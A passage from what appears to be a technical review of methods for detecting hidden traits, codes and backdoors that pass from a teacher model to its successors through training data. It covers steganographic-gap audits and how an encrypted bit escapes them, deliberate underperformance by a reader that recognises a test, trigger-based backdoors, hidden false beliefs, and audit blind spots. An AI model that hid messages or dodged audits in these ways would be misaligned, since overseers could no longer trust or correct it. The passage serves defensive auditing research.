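GPT-5 often returned an empty answer, perhaps because of its safety training. With the original GPT-4.1 as the trusted reader, the normalised gaps were only 0.10 and 0.20. The table also shows why an auditor needs both forms of the gap. The normalised gap peaked after 6,000 examples, but by then the traces had also become much less useful to the intended reader.

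The definition compares the best scores the two readers could achieve, but a prompted model may score below its best. The measured gap is too large if the trusted reader underperforms and too small if the intended reader does. An intended reader that recognises the test might underperform on purpose. Anwar and colleagues suggest keeping the trusted reader's identity secret and using several trusted readers. A gap that persists with very capable readers is better evidence of a code.

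The choice of task can affect the gap even more. In another experiment, the researchers added a sentence to half the traces suggesting that the model knew it was in an evaluation. They put every word into the letter cipher for the trusted reader but left the numbers unchanged. For mathematics problems, the gap was less than 1 point when the task was to give the answer, because the numbers were enough. It was 45 points when the task was to say whether the trace mentioned evaluation.

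### Messages that no fixed set of tasks will reveal

Anwar and colleagues prove in two incompleteness results that the gap can be exactly zero even when there is a hidden message. Both results assume that the writer and intended reader share a secret key, and that the two readers are equally good at using the open part of the text.

One result concerns facts missing from the test. Let $Y$ be the answer, 0 or 1, and let $W$ be an unrelated fact that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The writer encrypts and hides the bit

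$$S = Y \oplus W,$$

which is 1 when $Y$ and $W$ differ and 0 when they match. During the audit, nobody knows $W$. The intended reader can decrypt $S$, but $S$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the answer is, so it does not help and the gap is zero. In deployment, the reader learns $W$ and can recover the answer. If $S = 1$ and $W = 0$, then $Y = 1$. The trusted reader also learns $W$ but lacks the key, so a gap appears.

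For a language model, $W$ could be something it finds on the web or whether it appears to be in a test, so an auditor should make the test as similar to deployment as possible.

The other result is that for any finite list of auditing tasks, some text has a gap of zero on every listed task and a positive gap on a task outside the list. The writer can produce such a text by hiding a random bit unrelated to any listed task. The task outside the list is to guess that bit, which the intended reader always gets right and the trusted reader gets right half the time.

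Longer lists still help, because a message escapes detection only if it is useless for every task on the list. Anwar and colleagues recommend choosing tasks to match specific threats, such as passing on the location of a backdoor. They acknowledge that the method will miss content irrelevant to the chosen tasks, such as a watermark that only identifies the model that wrote the text.

### Why training data is a harder case

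To use this method, the auditor must be able to replay the text to both readers, observe their responses safely and see the effect of any hidden content during the test. These conditions usually hold when a model reads its own trace to answer a question. When the traces are used as training data, the auditor can still replay them and run the models in a sandbox, but the effect may not appear before the test ends.

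A student acquires a preference for owls because training on number sequences changes its weights. Showing one sequence to the untrained model may not have that effect. A successor might also be unable to read a teacher's code until it has trained on thousands of examples, in which case the auditor would be running the test before the intended reader exists.

The effect may also appear on prompts unrelated to the training data. Zhao and Zhong warn that testing only for the teacher's own trait can miss what the student has learned, because a different trait may have grown stronger. In experiments by Nief and colleagues, the trait also depended on the system prompt, so an auditor could test for the right trait in the wrong context.

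### A possible comparison of trained students

The same logic could apply to students after training. The comparison below is an extension that Anwar and colleagues do not test.

An auditor would choose two base models, the successor's own ($A$) and an unrelated one of similar ability ($B$). The auditor would train a copy of each on the teacher's traces, $D$, and another copy on control traces, $D_0$, from a teacher without the suspected trait. If $r_A(D)$ is the rate at which a student built on $A$ shows the trait after training on $D$, the gains and the gap would be

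$$G_A = r_A(D) - r_A(D_0), \qquad G_B = r_B(D) - r_B(D_0), \qquad \Delta_{\text{train}} = G_A - G_B.$$

The letter-counting experiment by Dubiński and colleagues provides all four numbers. Compared with their controls, the Qwen student, which shared the teacher's base model, gained 17.5 points, and the unrelated Nemotron student gained 0.2 points. The gap is 17.3 points and the normalised gap is 0.99, so almost all of the effect depended on the shared base model.

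This extends usable information beyond its original meaning. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that models fine-tuned with no frozen weights are a valid family of readers, but those models learn to predict a known answer from the text. Here, nobody trains the student on the trait. The student's gain reflects one training run, not the best possible use of the text, so a different learning rate or amount of data could change the result.

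A small gap would also be hard to interpret. Both students might learn a code during training, and some traits pass easily between unrelated models, as the preference for Reagan did in the Phantom Transfer experiments. An auditor would have to report each student's gain as well as the gap. The control traces also raise the missing-reference problem again, because they require a teacher known to lack the trait.

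The closest existing work avoids having to name a trait in advance. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and compare the resulting weight changes. They assume that a hidden trait changes the weights in much the same way each time, while the skills needed for each task vary. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average weight change and $S$ is the matrix that describes how the changes vary between datasets, they estimate the trait's direction as

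$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}.$$

This favours directions in which the student moves consistently, even if only slightly. Suppose four datasets move the student by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 along the trait's direction and by 9, 5, 5 and 1 along the direction of a skill. The two sets are uncorrelated, so the formula divides each average by its variance. The result is 200 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, although the skill's average is five times as large.

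Egan and colleagues tested the method on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, using seven new tasks. When they exaggerated the estimated direction, the student began to mention the animal in answers about other subjects, which revealed the trait. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

They describe the method as a screening procedure because it always returns some direction and does not establish that this direction is a trait. Reasoning traces could make the direction harder to interpret. A teacher's habit of checking its work or writing at length might appear in every dataset as consistently as a hidden preference. The method could then return the habit instead, and the auditor would have to examine the student's behaviour to tell which one it had found.

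## Checking the trained successor and its descendants

A developer who cannot confirm that the training text is free of hidden encodings can examine the model trained on it. The simplest check is to ask the model questions and count how often a trait appears in its answers. With access to the weights, the developer can also look for the trait in the model's activations.

### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test needs a set of questions, a rule for scoring the answers and a model for comparison. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a teacher's output can shift how likely a student is to name a given animal even when the teacher has no preference. The test therefore needs a student of a trait-free teacher as well as the untrained base model, to show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself.

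In the same experiments, trait probabilities often rose and then fell during training, so testing only the final model could have missed the peak. A developer who might release an intermediate checkpoint or use one as the next teacher should test that checkpoint separately.

Detecting a rare trait requires sampling many answers. If a model never shows a trait in 300 answers, the true rate is probably below about 1%, but it could still be 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 cases in every million conversations. The result also applies only to the conditions of the test, including the system prompt.

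### Activation probes and steering

An activation probe measures how far a model has moved from its base model towards a known trait. Vo and colleagues built one for a preference for owls. Let $h(M, q)$ be the activations of model $M$ at one layer after it has read question $q$. For a teacher $T$ that has the trait and a base model $B$, the direction of the trait is the average difference

$$d = \operatorname{mean}_q\,[h(T, q) - h(B, q)].$$

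Dividing $d$ by its length gives a direction $v$ of length 1. The probe's reading for a student $S$ is then

$$\pi(S, q) = v \cdot [h(S, q) - h(B, q)].$$

Suppose the activations were just two numbers, (1, 2) in the base model and (4, 6) in the teacher. Then $d = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. A student with activations (3, 3) has moved by (2, 1) from the base model, so its reading is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, or 40% of the teacher's.

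Vo and colleagues used three teachers and scored each one's descendants along a direction built from the other two, so one teacher's quirks could not inflate the scores of its own students. They also used different questions for building the direction and for scoring.

Researchers can test whether a direction can produce the trait by steering the base model with it. They can use the difference between the student and the base model as the direction, as Blank and colleagues did, without needing the teacher.

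### An owl preference over ten generations

Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait that passes to one student fades or persists in later models. They followed the owl preference down a lineage of models, each trained on the output of the one before.

The teacher was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 90 answers that praised owls. It continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only the replies that consisted of digits and punctuation. Generation 1 was a fresh copy of Qwen trained on those replies. It wrote the numbers used to train generation 2, and so on to generation 10, so only the teacher trained on text about owls.

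The researchers ran three such lineages. They asked each model the same 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each. The table gives the combined results and shows each probe reading as a share of the teachers' reading under the same system prompt.

| Measure | Teachers | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers mentioning owls, default system prompt | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
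| Probe reading, default system prompt | 1 | 0.75 | 0.575 |
| Answers mentioning owls, empty system prompt | 80% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Probe reading, empty system prompt | 1 | – | 0.27 |

The largest drop came at the first step, the only one where the training data changed from owl text to numbers. After that, both measures fell slowly. The probe reading was roughly proportional to $k^{-0.11}$, where $k$ is the generation, so it fell by only about 7% each time $k$ doubled. If that pattern continued, the reading at generation 100 would still be 0.45 times the teachers' reading. But ten generations are too few to show whether the trait eventually disappears or settles at a low level.

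With an empty system prompt, no generation-10 model mentioned owls in any of its 60 answers, yet the probe reading was positive on every question. The models had trained under Qwen's default system prompt, so the most likely explanation is that the behaviour became tied to that prompt, as Nief and colleagues found with wolves. A developer who tested only with an empty prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

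A steering experiment supports the probe's result. Vo and colleagues measured the difference in activations between each generation-10 student and the base model under the default prompt, and added it to the base model's activations. The base model then mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers under the default prompt and 18.9% under the empty one. The same procedure produced no mentions of owls with a control lineage whose first model had no owl preference.

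The students' weights therefore contained a change that could produce the trait even under a prompt where the students did not show it. But the steering was nearly as large as the activations, so the result shows only that the direction can produce talk of owls. It does not show that the students rely on that direction when they answer.

A positive probe reading is weak evidence without this second test. In another lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, so only 444 of its replies passed the filter and the preference died out. Under the default prompt, its descendants' readings were still 15% to 18% of their teacher's. Steering with their direction at the same strengths produced no owls, and their readings fell to about zero under the empty prompt. A decoy direction, built from two sets of questions about dolphins, also gave positive readings in the lineages that did pass on the trait.

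The three main lineages were favourable cases. The researchers chose one in advance and picked the other two because the filter kept most of their teachers' replies. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, all of which named owls every time, the filter kept between 1.5% and 96.5% of replies. Losing most of the replies can leave students with too little data. When the researchers cut a successful teacher's data to 444 examples, its students mentioned owls in 3.9% of answers to an earlier set of questions, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on all the data.

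The experiment is far from real practice in other ways. The trait was harmless and very strong, every generation started from the same base model, and the training text contained only numbers. The researchers also used LoRA, which makes transfer easier, and applied it at rank 16 to the attention layers only. The original study found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes those models.

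The probe requires teachers known to have the trait, which is its biggest practical limit. It can show whether a known trait is still present several generations later, but it cannot discover an unknown one.

### When repeated training strengthens a trait

Small inherited traits would be more worrying if each generation made them stronger. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) with seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness and a superstitious belief in luck. Unlike the number sequences, their training text openly showed the trait. They fine-tuned a model on a few examples, had it answer requests for advice, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers, and repeated the cycle. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its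 score rose at least 15 points above the first trained model's score.

Most traits faded or stayed about the same. With enough data, one persisted for at least 20 cycles without growing. Amplification was rare and depended on small details. The belief in luck grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but disappeared by the sixth cycle when the first model had trained on 26. When the researchers repeated the runs that had shown amplification, traits grew again in 43 of 170 runs that reused the original first model, but in only 1 of 170 runs that retrained the first model. In a separate experiment, in which the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, traits grew in 12 of 270 runs.

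Growth usually came with obvious damage to the writing. One model that expressed a belief in luck eventually wrote little except emojis. A developer would probably notice such a model, but the sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising dangerous plans.

The main exception was training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones, and continued training the same weights in each cycle. Traits often grew steadily while the answers remained mostly coherent, probably because each cycle pushed the model further from its starting point, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only makes an imperfect copy of the previous model. When the researchers restarted from the original model in every cycle, the growth mostly disappeared.

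Earlier studies also found amplification. GPT-2 became more politically biased when it was repeatedly trained on its own political documents, and in a separate study, training a model on its own outputs strengthened its preference for its own writing.

These results are a reason to restart each successor from a base model, as DeepSeek reportedly did for the last version of R1, rather than keep training the same weights on preferences for the model's own answers. However, Roe and colleagues used small datasets and LoRA, and asked only 12 questions per trait. Their results may also not apply to hidden traits, although the owl preference in Vo and colleagues' lineages faded too.

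### Why the location of a trait matters

A check can fail because it covers the wrong part of the network. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl compares traits that depend on the output layer with traits carried by earlier layers. The output layer turns the network's internal state into a score for each token.

A preference for a single word is easy to find after training. In Madl's test, a small Pythia model's probability of the preferred word rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%, even though that word was left out of the loss.

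To find the word, Madl compared the student's token probabilities with those of students that had no hidden preference and looked for the token that had become unusually likely. The word was among the top five candidates for all 32 students tested. Editing the word's entry in the output layer removed the preference with almost no other effect.

Sycophancy was much harder to isolate. The teacher agreed with users even when they were wrong. Madl measured the increase in how often students agreed with false claims and subtracted the increase for true claims, so that a general habit of saying "yes" would not count. Students acquired 63% of the teacher's effect even though the loss excluded words of agreement and correction.

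To locate the behaviour, Madl swapped parts between the student and its base model. The student's inner layers kept the behaviour when combined with the base model's output layer, but the student's output layer had almost no effect with the base model's inner layers. The token scan showed that something had changed, but no single word stood for the behaviour, and editing the most suspicious words did not reduce it.

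A backdoor was also hard to find. The teacher refused requests marked "restricted" unless a secret trigger was present, and its students inherited the rule almost completely. The requests were harmless, so only the rule resembled a real attack. The scan flagged words of compliance but did not reveal the rule. Madl then searched for an artificial prompt to make a student comply without the trigger, on the theory that a backdoored model would comply more easily. A Gemma student with the backdoor resisted more than clean models did, and a Qwen student looked no different from clean models.

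Madl also tried to predict transfer before training by measuring how closely the student's first weight update matched the direction of the teacher's change. This measure follows from the calculus argument about a shared start. It correlated with transfer at 0.95 in a small digit classifier, but did no better than chance for word preferences in a Qwen model.

These failures apply only to the checks Madl tried. The training prompts still contained factual claims or the trigger, and students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which makes transfer easier than it would be with ordinary traces. Madl did not probe activations for the backdoor. A probe like Vo and colleagues' might detect a trait in the inner layers, but it would need a teacher known to have that trait.

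### Finding unknown traits by comparing models

GradDiff searches the training data for an unknown trait. Other methods compare the model before and after training, which can narrow the search even when nobody knows what the model learned.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran both versions of a model on about 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first 30 positions in a text $x$, they calculated how much fine-tuning had changed the score of every token $v$,

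$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{after}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{before}}(x),$$

and noted the 100 tokens with the largest increases. They then ranked tokens by how often they appeared on these lists. A token can rank highly without ever becoming likely enough for the model to write it, so the method can detect changes that do not show in the model's answers.

They tested this on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. The top tokens pointed to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked highly because the model believed recipes score better when they include chocolate.

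A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. A trait with an unusual trigger could therefore stay hidden if none of the texts resembles that trigger.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) compared activations instead of token scores. Its method learns a dictionary of features that can describe a model before and after fine-tuning, and reserves part of the dictionary for what fine-tuning changed. The method was tested on ten fine-tuned models, including a Qwen model that had learned a preference from number sequences. For that model, one of the strongest features responded to cats together with structured numbers such as game scores, and another responded to numbers alone. An auditor could read these as clues to both the preference and the text that carried it.

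Such methods can still miss a trait that rarely affects the model's output. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was female. Two comparison methods found side effects of the training but not the assumption itself, which rarely showed in the model's answers to the 1,000 test prompts.

A real successor would be harder to check than most of these test models, which had learned only a few narrow things. Training on reasoning traces changes how a model plans, checks its work and formats its answers, and those changes could dominate any comparison with the base model. A developer could instead compare two successors trained on different teachers' traces for the same problems. That comparison would cancel out much of what both had learned about reasoning, but every difference between the teachers' styles would remain.

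The two successors might not share a base model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends feature dictionaries to models with different architectures. It presents the method as a way to find leads that researchers must then check by other means.

### Auditors that descend from the same teacher

Developers increasingly use models to audit other models. For example, Kocher and colleagues gave a GPT-5 agent their list of tokens and asked it to work out what the fine-tuned model had learned. An auditor trained on the teacher's traces could share the trait it was supposed to find. The risks below are inferred from how the methods work, not from experiments.

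The clearest problem is using a descendant as the baseline for a comparison, because subtracting one model's activations from another's cancels whatever they share. In Vo and colleagues' lineages, the probe reading was 0.583 of the teachers' value at generation 9 and 0.575 at generation 10. Both models clearly have the trait when compared with the original base model, but comparing them with each other gives a change of −0.008, which suggests only that the trait weakened slightly. A developer who compares each release only with the previous one could therefore miss an inherited trait.

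Control models can cause a similar error. Madl's token scan flags a word only if it has become more likely than expected from control students, which lack the trait. If the controls also descended from the teacher, the word would already be more likely in them, and the scan would flag it only after a larger increase.

A judge model with the trait might also consider it normal. For example, if the judge and the successor had both learned from the same traces not to mention side tasks, the judge might not count the omission as a fault. Using several judges would help little if they all came from the same lineage.

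In a test for hidden messages, a descendant that had learned the code could not serve as Anwar and colleagues' trusted reader, because it would gain as much from the text as the intended reader and the steganographic gap would shrink towards zero. It could be useful as the intended reader, though, because it might be able to read messages that an unrelated model would miss.

A developer can reduce these risks by keeping the original base model for comparison and using judge models from unrelated lineages. Provenance records would show which models are unrelated, except where a model had been trained on the teacher's output from the web.
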